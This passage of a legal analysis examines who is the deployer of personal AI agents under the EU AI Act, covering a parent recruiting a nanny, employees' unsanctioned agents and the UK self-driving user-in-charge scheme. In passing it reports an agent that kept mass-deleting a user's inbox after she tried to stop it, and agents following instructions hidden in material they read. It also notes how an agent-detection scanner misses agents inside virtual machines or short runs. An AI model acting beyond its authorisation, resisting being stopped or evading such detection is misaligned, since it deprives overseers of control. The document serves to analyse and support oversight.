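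EU consumer law dealt with mixed private and business purposes before the AI Act did. In *Gruber* (2005), the Court of Justice considered a farmer who bought roof tiles for a building that was partly a farm and partly his home. Although the living quarters took up slightly more than 60% of the building, the Court held that he could use the special jurisdiction rules for consumers only if the business purpose was negligible. The recitals of the 2011 Consumer Rights Directive are more generous and treat a buyer as a consumer unless the business purpose predominates. The word "purely" in Article 2(10) of the AI Act favours the stricter approach. But the definition of a deployer in Article 3(4) omits that word, so a freelancer with mixed purposes can argue that they are not a deployer and don't need the exemption from deployers' duties. An employee who uses a private account for the employer's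 work raises the separate question of whose authority the employee acts under.

### The household exemption as a guide

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a similar exemption for people who process personal data in a "purely personal or household activity". The Court of Justice has interpreted it narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer made web pages at home about her parish colleagues. The Court held that the exemption, then part of an earlier directive, did not cover her, because publishing the pages online made the information accessible to an indefinite number of people.

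*Ryneš* (2014) concerned a Czech homeowner who had fixed a camera to his house after repeated attacks on his family and property. The camera also recorded the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. The Court held that this was not a purely personal activity, because the surveillance extended beyond his private setting into public space. Losing the exemption meant that he had to follow data protection law, but the Court added that he might still have a lawful reason to film, such as protecting his property.

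On this approach, the parent's search seems fairly outward-facing, because the agent collects strangers' CVs, writes to former employers and sends names to a background-check company. But the agent publishes nothing, and the GDPR's recitals list correspondence as a possible household activity. A court could decide either way on whether the search is a household activity.

The GDPR cases are partly relevant to the AI Act because the Court reads the household exemption narrowly to protect fundamental rights, which the AI Act also aims to protect. But the AI Act's exemption depends on whether an activity is personal or professional, not on whether it stays within the household. In the Commission's example, a private individual who posts a deepfake on social media is exempt under the AI Act, although *Lindqvist* suggests that open publication takes a person outside the GDPR exemption. A court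 is also less likely to extend the AI Act's duties to private life because they are more demanding. A homeowner who loses the GDPR exemption must handle recordings lawfully, whereas a parent who lost the AI Act exemption would have to provide trained oversight of a high-risk system.

A parent could therefore be a controller under the GDPR, the party that decides why and how to process personal data, without being a deployer under the AI Act. The parent would then have to tell nanny applicants how their data is being used and answer requests for copies. The GDPR also restricts decisions that significantly affect people and involve no human. Where it permits such decisions, it generally gives the people affected a right to human intervention. A rejected nanny might therefore get more human involvement under the GDPR than under the AI Act's oversight rules.

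### Whether the company running the agent is the deployer

Most consumer agents run on their provider's servers. The provider chooses the model, writes its standing instructions and decides which tools it can use. If this means that the provider uses the agent "under its authority", the provider is the deployer in the parent's case, and the personal-use exemption does not cover the provider because it is acting commercially.

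The Commission's guidelines point against this. They define authority as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is actually used, and add that it "does not necessarily require technical control". Authority depends on who decides the purposes and how to use the system. *Actors*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, similarly describes the deployer as whoever decides whether and how to use an AI system and is responsible for that use. The parent decided to look for a nanny, chose the agent for the job and can accept or reject its shortlist. On this reading the company is only a provider, and the parent, the only person with authority over the use, is exempt.

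*Who is a deployer within the meaning of the European AI Regulation*, from the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF, puts more weight on control and distinguishes using a system from merely enjoying it. A bank's customer can ask a chatbot questions, but the bank controls how it answers, so the bank is probably the deployer. By analogy, a parent enjoys the services of an agent that the company controls. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* may allow this reading, because they interpret "use" broadly, to include building a system into one's own services, and accept that one company can be both provider and deployer of the same system.

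The official translations do not settle the matter. As Yesiltuna notes, the German word for deployer is *Betreiber*, or operator, which could easily describe the company running the servers. The Dutch word is *gebruiksverantwoordelijke*, roughly the party responsible for use, modelled on the Dutch term for a data controller. All 24 language versions are equally authentic, so a court could not simply prefer the English one.

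The Commission's reading is more convincing for a general-purpose agent that follows a parent's instructions. Unlike the bank's chatbot, which works for the bank, this agent works for the parent and must identify the parent to the people it contacts. If running the software were enough to make a company a deployer, the supplier of a hosted agent would also become one each time the childcare agency used it to recruit someone, and the Act's distinction between making and using a system would mean little.

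The answer changes when the company chooses the task. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give an online platform that ranks self-employed service providers for consumers as an example of a high-risk system. A company that runs such a platform for carers has decided what the system is for and how to use it, so the company is probably the deployer, and the parent is closer to the bank's customer. A carer would then have a deployer to complain to if a family found her through the platform, but not if the family used a general-purpose agent.

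The deployer is harder to identify when an agent starts tasks unprompted. Suppose a personal agent sees in the parent's calendar that the current nanny is leaving in June, and begins writing to candidates because its provider designed it to anticipate needs. The parent has authorised the agent in general terms but has not decided to use it for recruitment. The case for treating the provider as a deployer gets stronger as the provider chooses more of the purposes for which the agent is used.

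Making the company the deployer would have drawbacks. Suppose a provider has a million households, each agent takes ten consequential actions a day, and a filter sends 1% of them to human reviewers who need three minutes for each. That makes 100,000 reviews and 5,000 hours of work a day. Allowing for breaks, leave and training as in the agency's case, the provider would need almost 1,500 reviewers. A large company could afford that, but its staff would read families' correspondence and know much less than the parent about what makes a good nanny for that child.

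### Agents assembled at home

Suppose the parent instead downloads an openly available model, combines it with open-source agent software and connects both to the family's email. There may then be no company selling a finished agent, and the parent may be the provider. Under Article 3(3), the developer of an AI system becomes its provider by placing it on the market or by putting it into service under the developer's own name or trademark. Under Article 3(11), putting into service includes supply "for own use". According to the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, an operator that develops a system and then uses it is both its provider and its deployer.

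If this applied to the parent, the personal-use exemption would not help, because Article 2(10) removes only deployers' duties. The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) would not help either, because it does not cover systems put into service as high-risk. A home-built agent that ranks nannies is intended for recruitment, so its maker would need risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment even to fill one vacancy.

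The parent could argue from the wording that they are not a provider. They may have assembled existing parts without developing a system, and "supply" is a strained word for giving an agent to oneself. The best argument is probably the condition about a name or trademark, because a nameless set of scripts on a home computer has neither. The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive expressly defines a manufacturer to include someone who makes a machine for their own use, but the AI Act's definition of a provider does not itself contain such a phrase. The Commission's examples of own use also involve companies, public authorities and other organisations, not households.

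The parent is therefore probably not a provider, although the text leaves room for doubt. If so, nobody may have a legal duty to give the home-built agent a stop button. Makers of open-source components may have few duties, and the Commission's transparency guidelines confirm that they have none under Article 50 if their components are not AI systems in their own right. The parent has more technical control than any other consumer in this situation, but perhaps less help in using it.

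A parent who builds nothing may also become the agent's provider under Article 25, just as the agency may, by using it for recruitment when the original provider has effectively excluded that use. The article applies to other third parties as well as to deployers, so not being a deployer might not protect the parent. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the original provider must normally help the new one with documentation, information about known failures and technical access. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. On a literal reading, the parent could therefore have a provider's duties without the information needed to meet them. A court could avoid this by holding that a private instruction does not modify a product's intended purpose, or by reading Article 2(10) as protection for private users generally.

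### How other laws define the regulated party

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has no exemption like Article 2(10) and hardly needs one, because its duties fall on AI business operators. These are those that develop and provide AI and those that use such AI to offer products or services. A person who receives an AI product or service is a "user" and has no duty to supervise it. Operators must arrange human management and supervision for high-impact uses, which include hiring. A company that offers a personal agent to Korean families is therefore a regulated operator if the service counts as high-impact AI, even though the company does not choose their nannies. The childcare agency might also have no duty to supervise, because an organisation that only uses a bought recruitment tool internally could be a user too.

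Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law on 14 May 2026. The new statute, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. It governs automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions". The law firm Ogletree Deakins lists seven areas for such decisions, including employment and housing. It describes the regulated parties as developers, who create the tools, and deployers, including employers, who use them.

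An agent that ranks nannies fits the technical part of the Colorado law well. Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* explains that the definition covers technology that processes personal data to produce rankings, scores or recommendations for a decision about an individual. The parent using the agent fits the law less well, because the repealed law defined a deployer as a person doing business in Colorado, and the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) presents the new one as a law for companies. A law aimed at business conduct is unlikely to be meant for a household with a nanny, even if the word "employers" might seem to include one. Landlords are the clearer contrast with the EU, because Colorado's law expressly covers housing decisions, while the AI Act's list leaves out private tenant selection.

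The UK has no general AI statute and no general category of deployer, but the parent has legal duties in other roles. As an employer, the parent must not discriminate unlawfully when choosing a nanny, with or without an agent. The parent may also be a data controller and have to follow rules on automated decisions, although UK data protection law has its own household exemption. Neither role requires the parent to watch the agent or be able to stop it. For self-driving cars, however, UK law has created a specific role for an ordinary person using an automated system.

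### Whether the exemption is justified

The simplest argument for the exemption is proportionality. Article 26 is written for organisations that can train people, give them authority and keep records. A family hiring one person has no staff to assign to oversight and little reason to study how language models fail. Heavy duties might also encourage providers to blame consumers for faults that consumers could not have found.

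Privacy supports the same conclusion. A duty to keep logs would mean storing months of family messages, which a regulator checking compliance might have to inspect. The duty would also be hard to enforce. Most parents would not know it existed, and although market surveillance authorities can ask a company for its oversight procedures, they cannot realistically visit every home with a personal agent.

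However, the applicant loses just as much when the person hiring is exempt. The European Commission's draft guidelines justify strict rules for recruitment because hiring decisions affect people's careers and livelihoods, and they include the selection of self-employed people. One family's mistake closes off only one job, but households are a large part of the labour market for nannies, and many of them may use the same few agents. If an agent consistently marks applicants down for gaps in employment, someone who took time off to care for a relative could be rejected by family after family, none of which would see the pattern.

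The power imbalance between employer and applicant may be smaller in a household than in a company, which makes the two cases less alike. A parent is also likely to meet the applicants the agent recommends before hiring one as a nanny. But this doesn't help the applicants the agent has already rejected, who most need a person to review the decision.

The arguments for exempting parents from staffing, monitoring and record-keeping duties are strong, but the arguments for exempting them from notifying applicants are weaker. The agent could tell applicants that it had ranked them, and no regulator would need to enter anyone's home. The Council's 2022 draft kept some transparency requirements for private users, so lawmakers had at least considered a partial exemption. A notice would not make the parent a competent overseer, but a rejected applicant would learn from it that the parent may never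 have read her application, which would give her a reason to ask.

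## Employees who use their own agents at work

An agent that an employee uses for work without the employer's approval is called an unsanctioned agent. One example is an agent that a recruiter at an agency uses to process applications through a private account. The personal-use exemption does not cover the recruiter, because recruiting is their job. The recruiter may watch the agent closely and correct its mistakes. The agency would normally appoint the overseer, but it did not choose this agent and can't appoint an overseer for it if it doesn't know the agent exists.

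### How the agent gets in

With a private subscription, the recruiter opens an account under a personal email address and clicks through a consent screen that lets the agent read and send mail from the work mailbox. The agent runs on its provider's servers. The agency's mail system keeps the sent messages, but the record of how the agent ranked the applicants stays in the recruiter's account.

A browser agent works in a browser where the recruiter has already logged in to the agency's applicant database. It clicks the same buttons a person would, so the database logs every rejection, but under the recruiter's name even though the agent made it.

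The recruiter could also install open-source agent software, such as OpenClaw, on a home computer and give it a password or access key for the work mailbox. No company hosts this agent, and it can run all night. ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) notes that such an agent can access whatever its host computer can, and that IT departments have no clear point at which to control employees' personal agents.

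| What an overseer needs | Private subscription | Browser agent with the employee's login | Self-hosted agent on work email |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | The agency sees sent messages but not the ranking or the reasons | It sees every action, recorded as the recruiter's own | It sees sent messages, and the logs are on a home computer |
| Competence | It can't train or choose an overseer for an unknown agent | Same | Same, and the recruiter must also know how to secure the software |
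| Authority | It can instruct the recruiter but is not the provider's customer | It can instruct the recruiter and controls the database | It can instruct the recruiter but has no control over the computer |
| Time | It probably learns of a problem from a complaint | It might notice an impossible pace of clicks | It probably learns from a complaint, perhaps after a whole night's work |
| A working stop | It can cut off the mailbox but can't recall copied CVs | It can lock the login, which also stops the recruiter | It can cut off the mailbox but can't halt the software |

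The agency mainly lacks information. It can order the recruiter to stop and can disable a login within minutes, but only once it knows there is something to stop. Even then, the agent may keep running after its access is cut off. When an OpenClaw agent began mass-deleting the inbox of Meta's director of AI safety, she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer (Krebs on Security, 2026). An employer usually can't get to the computer that controls the agent. Many OpenClaw users have also left the software's administrative page open to the internet, so a stranger may have better access to the agent than the employer does.

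### How common it is

Most surveys count AI tools of any kind, so a recruiter who has a chatbot shorten an email counts the same as one whose agent rejects applicants. The surveys' figures for unapproved AI use are therefore at best an upper limit on how many employees use agents without their employer's approval.

The best-documented employer survey is Bitkom's *Beschäftigte nutzen vermehrt Schatten-KI* (2025). The German digital industry association commissioned telephone interviews with a representative sample of 604 companies with at least 20 employees in summer 2025. Private AI tools were in widespread use at 8% of companies, up from 4% a year earlier, and another 17% knew of isolated cases. About two-fifths did not know for certain whether their staff were using such tools, with 17% suspecting it and 24% doubting it.

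Surveys of employees produce higher figures. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people in which 58% of employees regularly used AI at work. Free public tools (70%) were more common than employer-provided ones (42%). Some 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. Employees may under-report rule-breaking, but they know what they did, which their managers often don't. In the trade press, *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month.

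Telemetry, meaning data collected automatically from computers, comes closer to counting agents. Canale and Soulis cite one security vendor's data from nearly 10,000 developer environments. Just over half had at least one MCP server, a small program that gives an agent access to tools or data, and 43% ran two or more AI coding environments. These figures call for caution because the vendor has an interest in the problem looking large, developers are not typical employees, and an installed program may be both approved and unused. The vendor's claim that security teams see only about a third of their organisation's AI is less reliable still, because it depends on an estimate of how much AI has gone undetected.

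IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which Canale and Soulis also cite, found that one in five breached organisations had a breach involving unapproved AI. Organisations with a lot of unapproved AI paid on average $670,000 more per breach. The extra cost may not come from AI, because companies that lose track of their software may also have weak security in other ways. IBM also sells security services, which gives it a commercial interest in these findings.

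### Whether the deployer is the employee, the employer or both

Being a deployer depends on having authority over the agent's use, and the European Commission's transparency guidelines appear to give that authority to the recruiter's agency. They state that employees who act under a company's instructions and control are not separate deployers, and that use on behalf of a professional deployer falls within that deployer's obligations. But both statements assume that the company is already the deployer, so they fit a recruiter who uses the agency's own agent as instructed. They do not explain how the agency would become the deployer of an agent that the recruiter chose alone.

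The recruiter meets the wording of the definition of a deployer, because a natural person can be a deployer and this one decided to use the agent, set its task and acted in the course of an occupation. But the deployer's duties are a poor fit for the recruiter, who would have to appoint a competent overseer with authority over hiring when only the agency can grant that authority.

The definition does not rule out two deployers of the same system. The recruiter could be responsible for choosing the agent, and the agency for letting its hiring depend on the agent. A rejected applicant would then have two parties to pursue, but each might assume that the other was overseeing the agent. Who counts as a deployer probably depends on what the agency knew and did.

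If the recruiter's manager knows about the agent, likes the faster shortlists and says nothing, the agency is very likely the deployer. Authority does not require technical control, and knowingly letting an employee use an agent is hard to distinguish from deciding to use it. The case is stronger if the agency presses staff to use AI. Mann and Holmes, in *Meta Officially Ties Employee Performance to AI Usage*, report that Meta has made AI use part of how it judges its staff. An employer that did this without supplying a suitable tool could hardly claim that it didn't expect staff to bring their own.

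A written ban changes little if managers know that everyone ignores it. EU data protection law assigns roles by what parties do rather than how their documents describe them, and a court could reasonably read "authority" in the AI Act the same way. The agency would then be the deployer despite its policy. It has a stronger argument that it is not the deployer if managers did not know about the breaches and had made some effort to find out.

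The hardest case is a recruiter who secretly runs another agent at home, even though the agency enforces its ban and offers an approved tool. The agency has made no decision about that agent and can't assign anyone to oversee it. Its position resembles that of the company in the Commission's example, which is not a deployer because it commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the advertising agency uses AI. The comparison is imperfect because an employer can give its staff orders that a client can't give a contractor's staff. Even so, the recruiter is probably the only deployer until the agency finds out.

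The Commission's definition of authority covers how a system's outputs are used, so an agency that learns that an employee's own agent produced a shortlist, and keeps interviewing from it, has arguably taken responsibility for the agent's work. The agency would do better to have a person review the rejected applications.

This reading fits the Act's duties to choose, train and support an overseer, which make little sense for an organisation that does not know there is anything to oversee. Canale and Soulis, who built a tool to find employees' own agents, also decline to claim that an employer is the deployer of a tool its employee uses without permission. But the reading rewards an employer for not looking, and one could argue that the agency should always be the deployer, since it benefits from the work and only it can protect applicants properly. Other laws reduce the reward for ignorance,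 because they can hold the employer responsible whether it knew or not.

### How the employer answers without being the deployer

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their employment, even if it did nothing wrong. An employer can also be liable for conduct it has banned. In the English case *Rose v Plenty* (1976), a dairy had forbidden its milkmen to take children on their rounds. One milkman paid a 13-year-old boy to help him and injured the boy by careless driving. A majority of the Court of Appeal held the dairy liable because the milkman was still doing the dairy's work, though in a forbidden way.

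A recruiter who uses a forbidden agent to clear the agency's queue is in much the same position. The result would differ if the recruiter copied the CVs for a private purpose. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who had published the payroll data of about 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not the company's business.

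The claimant must still show that the recruiter committed a wrong, for example by carelessly leaving the agent to work alone, since an agent can't commit one in law. Holding the employer liable is then easier under British discrimination law. The Equality Act 2010 makes an employer liable for discrimination by staff in the course of employment, whether or not it knew or approved, unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent it. An enforced ban, current training and a usable alternative would support that defence, but a forgotten policy would not. German law similarly lets an employer avoid liability for an assistant's wrongdoing by proving that it selected and supervised that person with proper care. Both rules give the agency a reason to find out which agents its recruiters are using.

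Data protection law applies to the agency more directly. The agency collected the CVs and decided why it needed them, which makes it the controller of that data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), issued by the EU's data protection authorities, explain that the controller is usually the organisation, not an individual employee, and that an organisation can be a controller without having access to the data. The GDPR also requires a controller to have a written contract with any company that processes personal data on its behalf. The agency probably has no such contract, because the provider's contract is with the recruiter.

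If the recruiter concealed the agent, they may be responsible for any processing the agency didn't authorise. The National Law Review reported that an earlier draft of those guidelines treated a person who processes data outside their role or authorisation as a third party for that processing. The agency would still have to explain how applicants' data left its systems, because the GDPR requires it to keep data secure and to ensure that staff process the data only on its instructions. In the *juris* case (2024), the Court of Justice held that a controller can't escape a claim for damages merely by showing that an employee disobeyed instructions.

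### What companies have banned

OpenClaw prompted a wave of bans in early 2026. Security experts told Fortune (2026) that it appealed to users because it had almost no restrictions, but that this also made it liable to leak data, run unintended commands and follow instructions that attackers hide in the material it reads. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, quoting the magazine *Wired*, describes a start-up founder who told his 20 employees to keep the software off company hardware and away from work-linked accounts. A Meta executive said he had told his team to keep it off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, presents this as a ban by Meta itself, although the executive described only an instruction to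 his team.

In China, government agencies and state-owned companies warned staff against installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to Palazzolo, in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use*. Employers also restrict products from established companies, and Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees*, reports that Microsoft temporarily stopped its staff from using Anthropic's model because of concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data.

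The wording of a ban determines which agents it covers. CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* begins by forbidding staff to install or use OpenClaw on any company device or in any company-managed environment. That plainly covers a work laptop, and perhaps a home computer connected to the work mailbox. It does not clearly cover a recruiter who forwards CVs to a private address and lets an agent at home read them there. The start-up founder's reference to work-linked accounts is broader, but forwarding might avoid that too.

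### What the employer can do

A ban gives the agency a clear rule to enforce, but it doesn't help the agency learn what its recruiters are doing and may encourage them to hide it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, reports that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned AI tools. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves almost as much risk as doing nothing. That result depends on the model's assumptions, but it fits the survey evidence.

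Supplying an approved agent can restore all five things an overseer needs. A business account can give the agency logs, administrator controls and a contract with the provider, and the agency can then choose and train an overseer. Only 26% of the companies in Bitkom's survey provided any generative AI to staff, and smaller companies were less likely to do so. Cost is one likely reason. There may be another from December 2027, when an agency that approves a recruitment agent clearly becomes its deployer and must assign people to oversee it, so some employers may prefer not to ask what their recruiters use. Supplying an approved tool also fails if it is much worse than the one the recruiter already has at home.

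The agency could instead ask staff to register their own agents. It would learn which agents exist and who runs them, though not what each one does. Registration depends on honesty, and the people with the most to hide have the least reason to register. If a recruiter registers an agent that screens applicants and nobody responds, the agency is knowingly tolerating an agent that the recruiter might otherwise have hidden. Someone therefore needs to read the register and have the authority to refuse an agent.

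The agency can limit access without relying on staff to be honest, by stopping outside applications from connecting to its mailboxes and giving each recruiter only the records they need. These measures do little against a browser agent, which uses the recruiter's own login, or against forwarded CVs. Limiting actions may work better. If the applicant database allowed only 20 rejections an hour from one login and held the rest for a colleague to check, it would slow a faulty agent even if nobody knew the agent was there.

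Canale and Soulis built a scanner to detect AI agents on Windows computers. It looks for programs connected to known AI services, checks whether they also run commands, and searches for traces such as configuration files. They tested it five times on one workstation with 12 simulated agents and nine ordinary programs. In most runs it found every agent, and it raised no false alarms. Two simpler rules based only on behaviour each wrongly flagged four of the ordinary programs.

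Those conditions were favourable because the researchers scanned seconds after each agent started. When they scanned for an intermittent agent at 40 random moments, they detected it 15 times. The scanner also missed an agent that ran for five seconds and another that ran inside a virtual machine. More fundamentally, if the agency scanned the recruiter's work laptop, it would probably miss both a subscription agent, which runs on its provider's servers, and a self-hosted one, which may run at the recruiter's home.

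Canale and Soulis designed the scanner to inform users, not block them. It shows employees a notice about the company's policy, which they must acknowledge. Canale and Soulis reason that most people use these agents in good faith, and that blocking agents pushes their use onto personal devices, where the employer sees even less. A notice seems right for a recruiter who did not know the rule, but it will do little to deter one who is deliberately hiding an agent.

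### How far the employer may watch its staff

An employer that searches for unsanctioned agents is also surveilling its employees. Canale and Soulis point out that even a scanner that records only the names of tools builds an hour-by-hour timeline of when a person works with an agent. Under the GDPR, the employer needs a legal basis for this, and employees' consent is rarely valid because they are not free to refuse. The employer would usually have to rely on its legitimate interest in security, collect no more data than it needs, tell staff in advance and probably carry out a formal impact assessment.

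The European Court of Human Rights set similar limits in *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017). A company dismissed an engineer after reading private messages he sent from an account he had opened for work. The Court found a violation of his right to private life, partly because the national courts had not established whether the company had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring. An agency that secretly read a recruiter's exchanges with a private agent would risk the same objection, even if its suspicions proved correct.

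Employees may also have collective rights. Article 2(11) of the AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, leaves countries free to protect workers more strongly against their employers' use of AI. According to Canale and Soulis, French companies with at least 50 employees must inform and consult the works council, the staff's elected representatives, before introducing means of monitoring. The French data protection authority generally regards permanent surveillance as excessive. German law goes further than consultation and lets works councils approve or refuse the introduction of technology that can monitor behaviour or performance.

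A January 2024 decision by the Hamburg Labour Court shows how this right can hinder oversight. An employer had allowed staff to use ChatGPT through their private accounts, and the works council asked the court to stop this. The court refused because the employer could not see when or how anyone used those accounts, and so was not monitoring staff. The ruling comes from a lower court and concerned a chatbot, but its reasoning extends easily to agents. The childcare agency would need the works council's agreement for a business account whose logs it could read, but might not need it for private accounts it could not see into.

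## The UK user-in-charge rules as a model for consumers

An employer that discovers a recruiter is using a private AI agent can take over overseeing it. A parent using an agent to hire a nanny has no employer to do this, and the AI Act frees private users from oversight duties without passing them to anyone else. British law on self-driving cars also frees an ordinary person from supervising an automated system, but it gives that person the smaller job of taking over when the car signals, and it makes a named company responsible for how the car drives.

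The scheme comes from *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers Great Britain, adopts most of the roles the Commissions proposed.

### Roles under the 2024 Act

Under section 1, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if one of its features lets it travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it, or monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The result depends on place and conditions, so the same car might pass on a dry motorway and fail in a town centre. If the car passes, the Secretary of State for Transport can authorise it under section 3. Section 4 requires the authorisation to specify where and in what circumstances the feature works, and whether it needs a user-in-charge.

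Section 46 of the 2024 Act defines the user-in-charge as an individual who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it while the feature is on. Every authorised vehicle must also have an authorised self-driving entity, a company with general responsibility for ensuring the vehicle continues to pass the test. The entity may be the manufacturer, a software developer or a joint venture between them. It must be competent, of good repute and financially sound, and a public register must name it.

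Section 12 allows the government to license operators for vehicles that will travel with nobody ready to take the controls. These operators would have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Section 53 makes it an offence to use a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight.

As of June 2026, nobody could be a user-in-charge because the authorisation scheme was not in force. Section 2 bars the Secretary of State from authorising any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect. The law firm CMS reports in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* that a consultation on ten draft principles ran until 9 September 2026, and it puts full implementation in the second half of 2027. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* page also gives 2027. Permits for automated passenger services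 have a separate legal basis, which took effect on 15 May 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). Because there is no record yet of how users-in-charge behave on British roads, the scheme can be judged as a model only on its reasoning.

### One journey

Under the Law Commissions' recommendations, a company seeking authorisation for a car feature that works on motorways in dry weather would first submit a safety case. The safety case would show why the feature's warnings give users enough time to take over and how likely users are to miss them.

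French law protects drivers only if they have followed the system's terms of use. The Commissions rejected that condition because manufacturers could write ever longer lists of exceptions and leave users to decide, for example, whether rain counted as heavy. The Commissions wanted self-driving features that will not switch on in conditions they cannot handle. Under section 48, users-in-charge lose protection if they deliberately interfere with the car's equipment to use the feature outside its authorised conditions, or know that someone else has. The Commissions' example is someone who blows a hairdryer at a temperature sensor so that the car does not detect freezing weather.

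While the feature is on, section 47 gives the user-in-charge immunity from offences arising from the way the car drives. If it speeds, the regulator takes this up with the authorised self-driving entity. Section 49 treats her as the driver for other purposes, so she must still have insurance, be fit to drive, pay tolls and make sure that children wear seatbelts. The Commissions distinguished between choosing a route, which she still does, and choosing a lane, which the car does. They also recommended that she not be allowed to sleep or use a handheld phone, at least at first, although she could read email on a built-in screen that cuts out when she has to take over.

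Then it starts to rain, and the car issues a transition demand, a signal that she must take control by the end of a set period. Section 7 requires a signal that any lawful user can perceive, including a deaf person. The Commissions recommended combining sound, lights and vibration. The car must continue to drive safely during the period and give a further alert when it ends.

The 2024 Act requires the transition period to be long enough for the user-in-charge to prepare and take over, but does not specify its length. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping sets a minimum of 10 seconds, in which a car at 70 miles per hour covers about 310 metres. The Commissions declined to choose a figure because research had not established a single safe takeover time. The time needed varies with traffic, the person and what they were doing. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated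 Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence that closed in March 2026, revisited transition demands.

If the commuter takes over in time, she becomes the driver. She keeps her immunity for problems the car has already caused, provided she drives as a careful and competent driver would in the circumstances. For example, if the car has turned the wrong way into a one-way street, she does not commit an offence merely by facing the wrong way when she takes the wheel.

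If the user-in-charge does not respond to a transition demand, the car must still deal with the situation safely. The Law Commissions expected it at least to make a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. Her immunity ends with the transition period, so she could be guilty of an offence if the car stopped unnecessarily on a motorway, but not if it parked itself safely and legally. The Commissions wanted her to be criminally liable for anything the car did after the period ended. Under section 48(2) of the 2024 Act, however, she keeps her immunity if an offence results from the car failing to handle her lack of response as its authorisation requires. Under section 49, treating her as the driver does not make her the cause of behaviour that she did not in fact bring about.

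The user-in-charge may need good records to benefit from these rules. In a criminal case, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and, usually, that no transition period had expired. The United Nations regulation requires lane-keeping systems to record when they are switched on or off and when they demand that the driver take over, but this evidence comes from a system that someone else designed.

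### Why the law does not ask the user to watch

The Law Commissions based the scheme on what they call the "problem of passivity". People find it harder to monitor a task than to do it, and once they stop watching the road they can do little to avoid an imminent collision. A law that required the commuter to keep watching would make her responsible for something she would probably fail to do.

An earlier consultation paper from 2018, by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, summarises the research. The longer a system works without trouble, the less often people check it. Both experienced users and beginners tend to rely on it when it is wrong. People tire faster when they are not actively driving, and are more likely to lose concentration when they only have to intervene now and then. Frequent false alarms lead them to ignore real ones. Pilots' manual flying depends on how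 much they have flown recently, not on their general experience, so even a skilled user can get worse at taking over. Much of this evidence comes from aviation and driving, but it fits Anthropic's finding that testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a coding session went on.

The Commissions distinguished monitoring from being receptive to a signal. For example, a person can hear a telephone ring without watching it. The Commissions therefore proposed that a car should count as self-driving only if it is safe enough with a user who responds to nothing but a clear and timely demand.

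Rules elsewhere place more duties on the user. German law requires the driver to notice "obvious circumstances", and French law requires a response to emergency vehicles. An international engineering standard gives the user of some systems the task of reacting to a burst tyre. Even attentive drivers often handle one badly, and such incidents killed 612 people in the United States in 2019. The Commissions feared that lists like these would be based on what the system could not do rather than on what a distracted person could do, and that companies would use them to blame users for the system's failures.

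The research supports the rule against relying on a person to watch passively better than it supports the transition demand, the car's request that the user take over. A person who has lost concentration or skill may take over badly, even after a clear warning. By 2018, Ford, Waymo and Volvo had said they would skip systems that depend on a human fallback, and some respondents told the Law Commissions that a user might need far more than 10 seconds' notice to take over a moving car safely. What the car does after a missed demand is therefore an essential part of the scheme.

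### When nobody is in the driving seat

The Commissions first proposed that the registered keeper, usually the owner, should oversee, maintain and insure a privately owned car that drives with nobody ready to take over. Respondents objected that private individuals lacked the expertise, especially for cybersecurity and software updates. In their 2022 report, the Commissions therefore recommended a licensed operator for every such vehicle, at least initially. They noted that these cars would appeal to people who cannot drive, who may not be well placed to take on technical duties.

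The operator's staff would not usually watch each car continuously. If a car stopped in front of a large object, it might send pictures to a remote assistant, who would see that the object was an empty bag and tell the car to continue. The car would still control its own movements. If staff had to watch the road and intervene in emergencies, the Commissions would class this as remote driving by a human.

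A remote centre may handle few requests for hours and then many at once, because a flood or a protest can affect a whole fleet. The Commissions concluded that operators must have enough staff for the busiest times, although they found little evidence on how many vehicles one person could handle. They chose to regulate the organisation, whereas German law requires an individual technical supervisor with an engineering or technician's qualification. They also decided against new criminal offences for individual assistants. Such offences could let a company blame overworked staff for its own failings.

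### The same roles around a parent's agent

The Law Commissions and Parliament designed these rules for vehicles. This section extends them to consumer agents by analogy, but doing so in law would need new legislation.

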